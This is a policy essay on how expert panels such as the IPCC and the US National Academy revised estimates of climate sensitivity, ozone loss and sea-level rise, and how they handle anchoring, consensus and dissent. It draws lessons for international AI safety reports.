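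In 1979 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated for the US National Academy of Sciences how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The group had results from two climate models. Syukuro Manabe, who built one of them, later recalled that his gave about 2°C and the other about 4°C, and that Charney chose half a degree as a reasonable margin on each side. The resulting range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, lasted for decades.

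| Assessment | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) | What supported the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | About 3 | Two models and the group's judgement |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 | Judgement about a larger set of models, which gave 1.9 to 5.2 |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 | Much the same, with newer models |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5 | None | Mainly models; the authors now called the range "likely" |
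| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 | 3 | Models, recent warming and past climates |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | None | The same kinds of evidence, with new low estimates from recent warming |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 | 3 | Four lines of evidence combined; models no longer counted directly |

In the last three rows, the range is one that the authors thought had at least a 66% chance of containing the true value.

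The detour in 2013 came from studies that calculated sensitivity from the warming already observed. They used an energy budget:

sensitivity = F × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN)

F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, ΔT is the warming so far, ΔF is the extra heating from all human and natural causes, and ΔN is the part of that heating the planet, mostly the ocean, is still absorbing. An influential 2013 study used this method to estimate 2.0°C, with a range of 1.2 to 3.9°C. That was lower than estimates from other methods, so the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range back to 1.5°C.

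Later research showed that this method had given results that were too low. The IPCC's 2021 report used newer values of 3.93 watts per square metre for F, 1.03°C for ΔT, 2.20 for ΔF and 0.59 for ΔN, which give 2.5°C. Scientists had revised the observed warming upwards, raised the heating from doubled carbon dioxide by 8%, and concluded that pollution particles had hidden more of the warming than they had thought. They had also learned that oceans have so far warmed most in places where feedbacks are weak, and that the feedbacks will strengthen as the pattern of warming shifts. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between 2.7 and 3.5°C, depending on the size of the shift.

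Hausfather describes how Kate Marvel of NASA and colleagues tested the method on simulated histories from climate models, whose true sensitivity they knew. The true average was 3.1°C, but the method gave 2.3°C, and only 1.8°C when the models followed the sea temperatures that had actually occurred.

The energy budget can't exclude high values of climate sensitivity, because the uncertain term, ΔF, is in the denominator. If ΔF is at the low end of its range, 1.53, the formula gives 4.3°C, while the high end, 2.91, gives 1.7°C. The best evidence against high values came from the last ice age. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood and colleagues, 2020) found that the amount of cooling at its coldest point counts strongly against values above 4.5°C. Values below 2°C were hard to reconcile with any of the evidence, whether from individual feedbacks,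 the recorded warming or past climates.

The range narrowed mainly because these kinds of evidence are largely independent and point to similar values. Suppose a sensitivity below 2°C starts with a 50% chance, and either of two independent lines of evidence alone would cut that to 20%. Each one divides the odds by four, so together they leave odds of 1 to 16, or a chance of about 6%. The IPCC allowed for some overlap between its lines of evidence and still halved the width of the range.

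### Was the old range a habit or a finding?

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that the range for climate sensitivity had lasted because its meaning changed. As Lahn recounts their argument, modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare one model with another. Assessment reports then used it as shorthand for how much warming to expect. By the time the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, presented the range to the first conference of the UN climate convention in Berlin in 1995, climate sensitivity was being treated as a property of the Earth that governments wanted scientists to measure. Van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an anchoring device, meaning that it held together groups who understood it differently, more than that it biased anyone's judgment.

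Past estimates of climate sensitivity give some support to the concern about anchoring. The IPCC's 2007 report lists the average sensitivity of the models available for each IPCC assessment. In 1995, 17 models averaged 3.8°C, yet the best estimate stayed at 2.5°C. The 1995 panel may have had good grounds for distrusting how the models represented clouds, but a new panel looking at those models for the first time would hardly have chosen 2.5°C. Derbyshire and Morgan (2022) also point out that assessments kept repeating the 1979 range even though climate modelling had become more sophisticated.

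Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University takes the opposite view to Hausfather, and thinks the Charney group knew so little that its range should have been much wider. Scientists then learned more about the climate but became more realistic about their uncertainty, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. On this account, the 2013 range was a real finding that happened to match a lucky guess. The coincidence is less remarkable than it looks, because the IPCC rounds its limits to the nearest half degree, which hides small changes.

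### A test for under-adjustment

Both accounts predict a stable range, so the range alone can't show which is correct. The direction of revisions helps somewhat. If an estimate uses all the available evidence, nobody can predict whether the next revision will raise or lower it. A panel that expects its next figure to be higher already has a reason to raise the present one. Repeated revisions in one direction therefore suggest that the panel has been moving too little each time.

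Suppose all the evidence supports a figure of 10, the last report said 4, and each edition closes 40% of the remaining gap.

| | Published figure | Revision | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last report | 4.0 | | 6.0 |
| First new edition | 6.4 | +2.4 | 3.6 |
| Second | 7.8 | +1.4 | 2.2 |
| Third | 8.7 | +0.9 | 1.3 |

If each edition closes only 40% of the remaining gap between the report's estimate and the right answer, more than a fifth of the original gap is left after three editions. Three editions take three years if the report is yearly and 21 years if it appears every seven years, so the same habit does far more harm when the interval is long. A reader who knew that the panel always closed 40% of the gap could have worked out the right answer from the first revision. That revision raised the estimate from 4 to 6.4, and 2.4 is 40% of 6, so the right answer was 4 plus 6, or 10.

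A panel that closes only part of the gap between its last estimate and the current evidence never catches up if the evidence keeps moving in the same direction. For example, if the estimate the evidence supports rises by one unit per edition and the panel closes 40% of the gap each time, each report will eventually be 1.5 units too low on the day it appears.

William Nordhaus applied a test of this kind to economic and energy forecasts in 1987 and found that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction. The test needs a long series, because three fair revisions will all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. For six revisions the chance falls to 3%, so a run that long would suggest anchoring, but six revisions take 42 years at seven-year intervals. A panel can test many figures at once, but if it tracks 20 unrelated figures through three revisions, about five will show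 a run by chance.

Some runs of revisions in the same direction have causes other than anchoring. The length of task that the best AI models can complete rises in every edition because the models improve, so the test for runs applies only to estimates of something fixed, such as what successive editions expect for the year 2030. A change in the measure can also produce a run, which is one reason the IPCC's steadily falling thresholds for dangerous warming are hard to interpret. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko showed in 2015 that an average forecast can move too slowly even when every forecaster reasons correctly, because each has seen only part of the news and the average gives too little weight to what any one of them knows. A panel can address this by having members share their evidence before they give their estimates.

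Estimates of climate sensitivity pass the test. The bottom of the range rose in 2007, fell in 2013 and rose again in 2021, and the best estimate also moved both up and down. The test can catch a panel that revises its conclusions too slowly, but a panel that ignored all new evidence would pass, because it would never revise anything.

A second test, which Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin set out in 2021, partly fills that gap. Evidence that narrows an estimate should usually also shift it, and on average the square of the shift should equal the fall in variance. If half the width of the IPCC's range counts as one standard deviation, the standard deviation fell from 1.5°C in 2013 to 0.75°C in 2021, and the typical shift would have been the square root of 1.5² − 0.75², or 1.3°C. The middle of the range moved by only 0.25°C, and a shift that small had about a 15% chance of occurring.

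This is weak evidence of something odd, and it has two possible explanations. The 2013 range may have been too wide, as Dessler suspected even before the 2021 report. Or scientists may still have been anchored on 3°C, a figure they all knew. The formal calculation published in 2020 makes the second explanation less likely, because anyone can change its assumptions and see how the result changes. On balance, habit probably kept the range in place through the 1990s, when it rested mostly on models whose results had begun to conflict with it, but by 2013 the evidence could support it.

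### Ozone estimates that would not stay still

The US National Academy of Sciences had the opposite problem. Between 1976 and 1984 it published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if people kept releasing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

| Year | Eventual loss of ozone | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | (first estimate) |
| 1979 | 16.5% | New measurements made chlorine more destructive in the models |
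| 1982 | 5 to 9% | Chemists revised the speed of several other reactions |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | Further revisions of the same kind |

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported the doubling in 1979 together with a British government report, which said scientists understood ozone too poorly for such figures to mean much. The Academy certainly didn't anchor on its earlier conclusions. Each committee ran the models with the latest laboratory results and published the output.

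The estimates moved far too much by the second test, under which the squared revisions should, on average, add up to no more than the initial variance. In 1976 the Academy gave an uncertainty range of at least 2 to 20%, which implies a variance of about 21 if read as a 95% range. Using the midpoints for 1982 and 1984, the squares of the three revisions add up to 187, nearly nine times as much. Either the first committee was much too confident or the later ones gave too much weight to the newest measurements, and both are likely. If each committee had moved only 40% of the way to its new result, the estimates would have been 7.5, 11.1, 9.5 and 6.9%, which is much steadier. Revising cautiously can therefore help when single results are unreliable.

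A reader in 1984 would have done better to consider the size of past revisions than to trust the latest number. The three revisions were typically about eight percentage points, so a fair reading of "2 to 4%" was anywhere from no loss to 11%. The reader could also have looked for findings that had stayed the same. Every committee agreed that CFCs destroy ozone, that they last for decades in the air, and that most of the damage would come long after their release, so a government that waited for certainty would have been unable to undo the damage.

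Even the low estimates of ozone loss implied serious harm. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Academy's 1982 report estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. A 3% loss would therefore cause 36,000 to 90,000 more cases, and a 16.5% loss roughly 200,000 to 500,000. The estimates differed by a factor of about five, but a cheap measure, such as replacing the gas in spray cans, was worth taking under either one. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

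The 1984 report also gave readers a reason to relax, because other gases might offset the effect of CFCs or even increase total ozone. A year later, British scientists announced that about a third of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted this because none included the reactions on the surface of ice clouds. The uncertainty ranges covered errors in the known chemistry but not the effect of reactions missing from the models. A panel on AI should expect its own ranges to have the same limitation, and state separately how much wider they would be if the models omit something important.

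The swings were politically damaging. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), an article critical of the case against CFCs, said that predictions had "fluctuated wildly" and that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might rise. The facts were right, but the article compared estimates that covered different chemicals. The chapter *Model Predictions* in a 1985 international ozone assessment lists how modellers had studied aircraft exhaust first, then CFCs, then related chemicals and fertilisers. An estimate for CFCs alone is not directly comparable with one for all gases together. If the Academy had published a table of its own estimates with the reason for each change, critics would have found it harder to use them this way.

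### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to collect private estimates before anyone opens the old report. Each member gets the question and a list of the new evidence, and writes down a figure and a range. The panel later publishes the average beside its final figure. If the private average is 8 and the final figure is 6, readers can see that the figure fell during drafting and ask why. This takes each member a few hours for perhaps ten questions. It works badly for well-known figures, such as the 3°C estimate of climate sensitivity, because members already remember them. For those, members could first write down reasons why the old figure might be wrong. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues tried this in 2000 with German car experts who had heard a suggested price for a used car, and it reduced the effect of that price on their valuations.

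A stronger remedy is to have a separate team draft some findings from scratch. The team gets the question and access to the literature but not the old chapter, and none of its members should have worked on the series before. The panel then compares the two versions. Doing this for a whole report would nearly double the work and discard wording that reviewers spent months correcting. Redrafting three findings per edition might take four people three weeks. The panel could choose one finding for its importance and the other two at random, so that authors can't tell in advance which of their paragraphs will be redrafted.

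The 2020 study of climate sensitivity did this job thoroughly for the IPCC, but it took 25 scientists about four years. It was not fully independent, because Piers Forster worked on it and also helped lead the IPCC chapter that used it. In a small field, the same people will often be on both teams, and the panel should name them.

A published change log is the remedy that gives the most benefit for the effort. It quotes the old and new findings side by side and records whether the change came from new evidence, a different reading of old evidence, a corrected mistake, or a new definition or scope. The IPCC has published a similar table within a single edition, with passages headed "replace" and "with". One entry keeps the best estimate of climate sensitivity and both ranges around it, but adds confidence ratings, high for the lower limit of 2°C and only medium for the upper limit of 5°C.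 It also drops a statement that the true value is virtually certain to be above 1.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 report also has a chart of every estimate since Charney's, with the evidence each assessment used. A non-specialist can learn the history of the subject from it in a few minutes.

A change log can make anchoring worse if authors have to give reasons only for changes, because tired authors will then change less. The log therefore also has to include the main findings that stayed the same, with a line on what new evidence the authors considered and why it didn't change their conclusion. For a report with 30 main findings, this takes perhaps five pages and a week of one editor's time, if authors write their entries while drafting. Reconstructing the reasons afterwards takes longer and makes the reasoning look tidier than it was.

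Finally, a panel needs a rule for withdrawing a finding, so that it doesn't quietly drop one or leave it standing out of embarrassment. The IPCC took almost three years to withdraw its claim about Himalayan glaciers. Three conditions would cover most cases:

- The main source has been retracted or has failed an independent check, and the remaining evidence would not support the finding.
- Nobody on the panel can reconstruct how its predecessors reached the finding.
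- New evidence puts the best estimate outside the range that the panel published.

Any member could ask the panel to decide whether to withdraw a finding, and the panel would have to answer within two months. It should put the withdrawal notice on the old report and in the next one, because people go on downloading old reports for years. Critics will use withdrawals against the panel, and interest groups will demand them for findings they dislike. Written conditions for withdrawal help with both problems, because the panel can show that it treats welcome and unwelcome findings alike.

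### How the International AI Safety Report shows its changes

The AI Safety Report does more to show what has changed than most first attempts. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues open with a page of key developments since January 2025, include a short "Updates" passage in each section, and list the subjects they dropped in a footnote. The two key updates of 2025 have the same purpose. The one on safeguards, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), aims to document "what has changed" since the first edition.

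Almost all of this describes changes in the world or in the literature. The passage on loss of control, for instance, lists progress in the abilities of AI agents and new experiments on deception. It doesn't quote the previous edition's conclusion or indicate whether the authors still hold it. Anyone who wants to know has to compare the documents side by side, as in this table.

| Subject | Earlier text | 2026 edition | Is the difference explained? |
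|---|---|---|---|
| Length of coding tasks that AI agents complete | Over two hours (October 2025) | About half an hour | Only if the reader notices the success rates |
| Loss of control | A broad consensus that current systems lack the necessary capabilities (January 2025) | The same conclusion, but the summary no longer mentions a consensus | No |
| Employment | Little change in overall jobs or wages (October 2025) | No overall effect, but signs of falling demand for young workers in some exposed occupations | Yes, by new studies |
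| Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | Covered (January 2025) | Left out | Yes, by the narrower scope |

In the top row, the first key update counted tasks that agents complete half the time, while the 2026 edition counts tasks that they complete "reliably". Both figures are reasonable, but without a sentence explaining the difference, they look like a large step backwards in four months.

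The missing consensus is more troubling because it could mean that experts have begun to disagree, that the authors no longer trust the claim, or that an editor shortened a sentence. These explanations would mean very different things to a government, and only the people involved in the revision can say which is true.

The third edition, due in early 2027, will have to revisit that sentence. The break-in at Hugging Face happened after the 2026 edition appeared. The new edition could treat it as evidence that current systems do have some of the capabilities in question, or argue that it fell well short of what the report means by loss of control. Either answer would be defensible, but the new edition should quote the February 2026 wording next to its own and state whether it is confirming, revising or withdrawing the earlier claim.

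## Reaching agreement while recording disagreement

A statement that experts agree means little unless readers know how the panel determined this. Suppose five experts put the chance of a certain AI disaster in the next ten years at 5, 10, 10, 20 and 40%. The panel could summarize these estimates in at least four different ways.

| Decision rule | Message | If the most worried expert moves from 40% to 90% | If the least worried expert moves from 5% to 1% |
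|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must accept the sentence | At least 5% | At least 5% | At least 1% |
| Middle estimate (median) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 17% | 27% | About 16% |
| All estimates shown | 5, 10, 10, 20 and 40% | 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90% | 1, 10, 10, 20 and 40% |

If every expert has to accept a sentence about the risk, the least worried expert decides how strong it can be. Reporting the median estimate limits the effect of exaggeration in either direction, but it doesn't show whether any expert put the risk at 40%.

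These differences can change a planner's decision. Suppose a government can pay 15 million euros for a safeguard that would prevent a loss of 100 million if a disaster occurred. Buying it makes sense only if the chance of the disaster is above 15%. A planner using the median would keep the money, one using the average would spend it, and one told only "at least 5%" couldn't decide. The full list shows that two of the five experts would buy the safeguard, so the planner knows whom to ask for their reasons.

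Opinion on AI is spread out in a similar way. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put it at 10% or more. A report that gave only the median would have left out these higher estimates.

Panels can also reach agreement by being vague. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July 2026 that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". People who put the chance at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two can both sign that sentence.

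The IPCC has never fully settled which kind of agreement it wants. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, report that some participants and observers think its findings represent only what nearly all scientists would accept, while others think they cover the full range of expert opinion. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC asked authors to seek the "full range of views" but did not explain how.

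Panels still have good reason to seek consensus. Governments can act more easily on one answer than on forty, and a panel that never agreed on anything would be useless to them. The philosopher Boaz Miller has proposed three signs that a consensus reflects knowledge and not just social pressure: the experts share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and the people who agree come from varied backgrounds. Researchers on AI risk often lack shared standards. They don't yet agree on what laboratory experiments on deception show about systems in ordinary use, so an early consensus on that question should make readers a little suspicious.

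### How governments approve an IPCC summary

The IPCC separates agreement among authors from approval by governments. Each chapter's authors settle its text among themselves. Governments then "accept" the chapters as a whole. According to IPCC (2021), acceptance means that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, but it involves no line-by-line discussion. Only the summary for policymakers, about 40 pages drawn from a report of more than 1,000, is approved line by line.

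De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, describe how governments approve a report's summary. Governments comment in writing on drafts, and the report's authors revise the summary. Delegates then meet the authors for about a week, or two weeks if online. The draft appears on a screen with every change marked. Any member government may object to any sentence, although a small group of countries does most of the talking. The authors assess each request and suggest wording that fits the evidence.

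If the plenary can't agree on a sentence, the chair can send the disagreeing delegates to a huddle at the back of the room. For harder disputes, the chair sets up a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who must stay neutral. The group brings its wording back to the plenary, and a sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, and the IPCC would face severe criticism if it overrode them. They have much less power to prevent deletions, because governments can agree to remove a scientifically sound passage and authors are under strong pressure to compromise. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became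 "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed the next day.

The rules also let a government record its disagreement in a footnote. Delegates rarely want their country's name in the summary, so they usually ask for a note in the minutes instead, which hardly anybody reads. *Beyond consensus* (van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen, 2010) found the same problem with scientific disagreement. The chapters reported diverging views, but the summaries didn't indicate where, so a policymaker would have had to read the entire assessment to find them.

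After approval, authors may make substantive changes to the chapters only to keep them consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing (IPCC, 2024). Readers often find this rule suspicious because a summary is supposed to follow from the report. The list is a reasonable safeguard because anyone can use it to check whether governments have altered the science through the summary.

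### What changes between draft and final text

The best evidence on government approval comes from comparing drafts with final texts. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) did this for the eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. The researchers also classified all 886 revisions to the fifth assessment's summary on climate impacts by purpose. The summary's writers made 598 of these before the plenary in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 revisions made in the plenary more often concerned policy relevance, extra examples and emphasis.

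This suggests that most government comments make a summary longer and somewhat more useful, without distorting it. But Katharine Mach and Christopher Field had helped lead work on the impacts summary, and the team itself judged the purpose of each revision. A critic might also call some changes of "emphasis" dilution.

Mach and colleagues found a clear loss of content where a text touched on who should cut emissions. The fifth assessment's summary on mitigation lost three figures, with ten panels in all, that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time, and several did not want such comparisons in a document they had approved. Some authors complained that the summary had become the work of policymakers.

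How the session is chaired and the mood in the room also seem to matter. A box on dangerous climate change disappeared from the synthesis report, while a box on the same subject in the summary on impacts grew by a third.

Negotiators can also remove single sentences. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* reported that when the 2023 synthesis report was being approved, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out. The summary discusses fossil fuels elsewhere, so readers still got the underlying facts but not a plain statement of the cause.

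Governments also influence a summary through the authors. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, matched 3,646 government comments on the draft of the 2022 summary on mitigation to the authors responsible for each passage. Authors incorporated 31% of the comments overall, and they were more likely to accept a government's comment when more of them worked in its country. Authors employed by governments did not show this pattern, so direct orders are an unlikely explanation. Crippa and Bayer think academics have a career interest in keeping good relations with the government that funds research and makes appointments.

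That explanation is less certain than the pattern. In an experiment with IPCC authors, changing the nationality of the government behind a comment made no difference. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to the artificial setting. Authors may also just understand their own country's comments better, or have discussed the points with its officials beforehand. Either way, abolishing the plenary would not remove national influence from a body's text.

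### Whether an AI panel should copy it

Line-by-line approval gives some protection against governments later disowning a text, though less than its supporters claim. In UN climate negotiations, delegates generally treat the approved statements as settled, and campaigners have used them as evidence in court. But in 2018, when governments approved the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

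The drawbacks would probably be greater for AI than for climate. Governments need several weeks to study a draft before they can negotiate it, so approval might add two months to the current production lag of about two months. That would raise the average age of the evidence in a yearly report from eight months to ten. The IPCC can bear such a delay more easily because most of its evidence stays valid for years.

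Governments would also dilute the most useful passages. A chart of each country's share of AI computing power, based on the UN AI Panel's figures, would be the same kind of comparison that governments removed from the 2014 climate summary. Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all the leading models, so those two governments would have a direct interest in a large part of every report.

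An AI panel can get most of the benefit of government review without giving governments a veto. Governments could have four weeks to comment in writing, and the panel could publish each comment with a reply and the names of the report authors who wrote the reply. A government that still disagreed could attach a one-page dissent under its own name. The ozone panel shows that governments will use a text they haven't negotiated if a treaty gives them a reason to. Without such a treaty, some governments will ignore an AI report they didn't approve, though approving it wouldn't guarantee that they used it.

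### The ice missing from the 2007 sea-level range

Authors can leave out important information even when governments don't pressure them, as a dispute over the West Antarctic ice sheet showed. The sheet contains enough ice to raise sea levels by about five metres. In 2001 the IPCC judged it stable for the coming century and gave highly uncertain figures for how fast it might disintegrate after that.

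Then the ice began to behave in ways the models could not explain. In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it started flowing faster into the sea. The ice-sheet models of the time did not include this kind of collapse, so the authors of the 2007 report could no longer rely on them. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), list four options they had:

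- use the models anyway and explain their limits
- publish several rough estimates made by simpler methods
- present the calculated figures as a probable lower bound
- leave out any future acceleration of the ice.

The IPCC chose to leave rapid changes in ice flow out of the sea-level projections in its 2007 report. The summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text warned that larger values were possible and that nobody could yet give an upper limit. But the top of the range was lower than the 88 centimetres in the 2001 report, so a hurried reader would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, when scientists were in fact becoming more worried about the ice.

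Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then anchor on that number. Most governments had by then accepted the basic climate science, they argued, and needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than another consensus. They proposed using observations and experts' judgements where models fail, and commissioning short reports on special dangers, perhaps from competing teams (extracts in Grist, *Climate change the limits of consensus*).

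*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply in the journal *Science*, called several of their statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Pielke (2007), in *Sea Level Rise Consensus Statement and Next Steps*, reported that polar experts met in Texas that spring to seek more agreement on West Antarctica's ice and concluded that substantial uncertainties remained.

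Later interviews mostly support the reply. Jessica O'Reilly interviewed scientists who had studied or assessed the ice sheet, and *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) concluded that the earlier agreement fell apart mainly because of new data. The way the IPCC had formed its writing teams and divided the subject between chapters made the uncertainty harder to handle. None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to extracts in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012). People don't always notice such pressure or admit to it, but the finding deserves some extra trust because it weakens an argument that Michael Oppenheimer, who co-wrote the study, had made earlier.

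The authors seem to have been honest about their disagreement but handled it badly. They printed no number because they had no consensus on one, and the figures they could calculate took its place. Another working group in the same 2007 assessment gave a range for the long-term contribution of both ice sheets and stated its confidence in it. A climate scientist interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* complained that the IPCC had not put the range and the warning in the same place, so reporters and officials took the range as "the full story".

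The authors could easily have written a better sentence, such as "Sea level will probably rise by at least 18 centimetres, and we cannot give an upper limit because we do not understand how fast the ice sheets could flow." Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, would also have wanted them to explain openly why they had become less certain since 2001. Both changes would help an AI panel, which will often understand the effects of existing systems fairly well but know very little about the effects of future ones.

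### Do scientists err on the side of least drama?

Brysse and colleagues see the West Antarctic case as part of a pattern. They argue that scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. They call the resulting tendency to underestimate danger "erring on the side of least drama", and suspect it is stronger in groups than in individuals.

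Part of their evidence comes from earlier studies, which found that climate projections had more often been too low than too high. They also cite a case from ozone research. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman then said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, a hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to those in some Antarctic years.

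They also interviewed scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, thought that climate scientists' own best guesses had often been more pessimistic than the figures in IPCC reports. James Hansen (2007), then at NASA, had similarly complained of "scientific reticence" and noticed that researchers who played down the dangers seemed to do better at winning grants.

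Ordinary statistics can produce the same tendency without any fear of criticism. Researchers usually accept a new effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. This limits false alarms to one in 20 cases where there is no effect, but many studies are so small that they miss a real effect half the time. That standard may be sensible for a science journal, since a later study can find what an earlier one missed, but it's a poor one for warning about an irreversible danger.

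The theory has several weaknesses. The cases are few, and some overlap, since faster ocean warming also makes the sea rise faster. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than later occurred. They also accept that other explanations are possible, such as a climate system that changes faster than anyone could have extrapolated. Shanklin's remark was about what other people believed.

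The best-known counterexample is the Himalayan glacier error. The IPCC's 2007 report on climate impacts stated, in its chapter on Asia, that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick can't melt that fast. The claim came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine interview. The date may also have come from a misreading of 2350 in an older study. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but its authors did not correct it. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010, after glacier specialists objected publicly.

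This error overstated the danger, and it got through three rounds of review. It doesn't refute the claim by Brysse and colleagues, which describes a tendency to underestimate and mainly concerns the physical science reports, not those on impacts. But if a few underestimates count as evidence for that tendency, a large overestimate must count as evidence against it. The 2035 date appeared only in a chapter, not in the summary, so governments had accepted it without discussing the line. An AI panel that checks its chapters less carefully than its summary could make the same mistake.

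Even if expert panels do tend to understate risks, readers can't use that tendency to correct a particular finding. Nobody knows how large the correction should be, and authors who have heard of the theory may already have made one. It is also unclear whether the pressures on AI experts lead them to understate risks or overstate them. Climate scientists mostly feared being called alarmist, but an AI researcher can lose standing with some colleagues by predicting catastrophe and with others by dismissing it, and there are funders on both sides. Companies may want the public to think their models are both safe and extraordinarily powerful. A panel should therefore look for errors in both directions and not assume that its reports are too mild.

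### What agreement means at the two AI bodies

The International AI Safety Report leaves the final decision to its chair, Yoshua Bengio, which is quick and prevents any single contributor from blocking a sentence. The January 2025 edition also followed the rule that authors must state disagreements. It reported that some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be severe.

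That passage is much more informative than a compromise would have been, but it contains no numbers. Readers can't tell whether each view had three supporters or fifty, or whether those supporters worked on the report. They also can't check whether the chair, who is well known for his concern about the subject, described the other views fairly, though there's no sign that he didn't.

The UN AI Panel claims only a "broad consensus", and its disclaimer calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). Members therefore don't have to fight over every sentence, but readers can't tell how much support any particular finding has. Suppose the report makes 40 points and each of the 40 members rejects one. The disclaimer would be accurate whether the objections were spread evenly, leaving every point with 39 supporters, or all concerned the same point, leaving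 it with none.

The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and it could record those among its own members with very little effort. Such a record is most needed for severe risks. Jackson and colleagues note that both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the numbers in them are contested, and that analysts usually leave the disagreement implicit by describing several scenarios or discussing it in general terms.

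People who think AI risk is overstated object that these reports present speculation as science. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that ordinary measures such as audits and better security can handle most of its dangers. In this view, a long section on loss of control distracts governments from harms that are already happening, even if every sentence is hedged. It also gives them a reason to restrict access to AI, which could concentrate power in a few companies.

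Those who think the risk is understated have the opposite complaint. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within about three decades at 10 to 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, think extinction is likely if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. To them, a sentence calling for further research on "emerging risks" fails to convey how serious and urgent the danger is.

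Kapoor, Narayanan and Hinton all contributed to the 2026 AI Safety Report. This is a good sign of its breadth, but readers can't see how much the three disagree. A government might learn more from a report that printed their estimates side by side, with half a page of reasons from each, than from a paragraph that all three could tolerate.

### Four rules for recording dissent

**Votes on key findings.** Each member marks perhaps 15 main findings as "agree", "disagree" or "outside my field", and the panel prints the totals. This takes about an hour. David Guston, who studies science policy, has argued that scientific assessments should include votes, because a panel that hides its disagreements behind a consensus isn't fully democratic. The biosecurity board's vote of 12 to 6 on a bird flu paper gave outsiders a much better idea of how divided it was than the word "majority" would have. Members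 need the "outside my field" option because, on a panel with one economist, 38 votes for a finding about wages would be weak evidence.

Voting can lead people to treat science as an election. Members from allied countries could vote as a bloc, and a chair could win a large majority by weakening the wording until nobody objects. The ballot should therefore be secret, so that no employer or government can check how its people voted. Members should vote on a sentence that includes a number or a clear event, and they should do so before they hear the chair's opinion.

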